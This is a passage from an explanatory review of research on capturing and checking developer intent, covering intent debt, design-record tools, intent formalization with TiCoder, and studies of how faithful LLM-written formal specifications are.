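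Suppose the developer of the discount function stored the rate as a fraction because the supplier's data arrived in that form. A model might explain that fractions avoid dividing by 100, which is a real advantage, and this explanation would probably count as helpful. But if the supplier later switched to percentages, only someone who knew the actual reason would expect the function to need attention.

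Matching an expert's reason doesn't prove that it is the actual one either. Experts on Stack Overflow are often recommending a solution to a stranger, so their reasons are arguments for the advice and may not be why the stranger adopted it. People also leave out reasons that seem obvious or embarrassing.

The models were weakest on reasons that depended on a project's circumstances. In one case, the developers chose Debian as the operating system for a container image (a package for running software), partly because reworking code from other systems would take time. The models' explanations typically lacked such practical details. A newer model might mention this rework more often, but it would still need information about the project to determine whether it had influenced the decision.

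### Recording intent before it is lost

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses "intent debt" to mean the absence or erosion of explicit goals, constraints and rationale. The term extends "technical debt", the extra work that messy code causes later. Storey describes a student team whose progress stalled in week eight because simple changes kept breaking things. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

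Storey argues that developers should record intent when they make a decision, since recovering it later can be difficult or impossible. They can do this in an architecture decision record, a short document covering what the team decided, why, and what it chose not to do, or in a test written to express the purpose of a feature. Storey thinks recording intent matters more now that AI writes code, because human authors used to express much of their intent through names and design.

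Storey reports that some practitioners disagree, arguing that how a team arrived at its current code doesn't matter and that developers can reconstruct whatever they need. The OkHttp issues show that developers can sometimes do this, but only if someone left a record, and 29 of the 63 commits had no stated need. Storey's case for keeping such records rests on argument and anecdote, though, so it doesn't establish that they are worth the effort.

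Several tools are meant to make it easier to record the reasons for code. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that links user needs, decisions, code and tests in a guided path. AI suggests additions and looks for outdated material, while people decide what matters.

*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes Sdlicit, a tool that records design decisions before code is written. Sdlicit turns a client's brief into a statement of work, then questions the engineer about each decision and challenges assumptions. It generates requirements and test scenarios from the approved answers. Its documents contained an average of 85.6 links to one another, compared with 15.8 in a conventional workflow. But Sdlicit creates these links while producing the documents, so a high count was almost guaranteed. A link between two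 documents also doesn't show that either one captures what the client wanted.

*Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) proposes a method for whole teams in which specialists write down and review the intent of a change before an AI agent builds it. The change isn't finished until the team has updated a shared record of its decisions. About ten employees at one company have used the method, opening 19 changes so far. Most team members describe it positively, but a controlled experiment is planned and hasn't yet been run.

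### Checking a specification against what someone meant

Written intent can still be ambiguous, as in the earlier request to remove duplicates from a list. Lahiri therefore proposes intent formalization, the translation of an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. These range from single tests to logical rules that a program must obey for every input. Such a specification covers intended behaviour, so it could require free delivery from 50 upwards without recording why the shop chose 50.

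Checking a specification against what a person meant requires examples of correct results. The specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all of them. Its completeness is the share of wrong results, made by altering the correct ones, that it rejects.

In an example from Lahiri, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists and allows no repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], and rejects [2, 5] and [2, 2, 3]. But it also accepts [2] and an empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. It rejects two of these four wrong results, so its completeness on them would be 0.5. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated check found the gap.

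The correct examples still have to come from the user. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that make them produce different outputs, and has the user mark which outputs are right. For example, a user who rejects [2, 2] as the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] shows that the program should remove duplicates. In a 2024 study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study used small benchmark problems, and users can only settle the ambiguities that TiCoder's questions cover.

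If a model writes the specification after seeing faulty code, it may copy the bug, just as it may when writing tests. Here is how the faulty delivery function would fare against three possible specifications:

| Specification | Faulty function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The charge is either 0 or 5 | Passes | Too weak to detect the bug |
| The charge is 0 above 50 and otherwise 5 | Passes | Copies the bug |
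| The charge is 0 from 50 upwards and otherwise 5 | Fails | Exposes the bug |

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications written by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro. The models were given the requirements and code for 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong, but weren't told which. A conventional verifier then checked the programs against the specifications. Some wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak or described what the faulty code did instead of what was required. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem. HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model reasons about the program in ordinary language, was better than the specifications at predicting whether a program met its requirements.

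The programs were solutions to contest problems with written requirements, so the models had a clearer statement of intent than many developers leave. Without such a statement, it is hard even to decide what counts as a correct specification. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a tool that recovers specifications from a developer's conversations with a coding assistant, and accepts a specification if a model can use it to regenerate code that behaves the same. By that standard, a specification that reproduced the delivery bug would count as correct.
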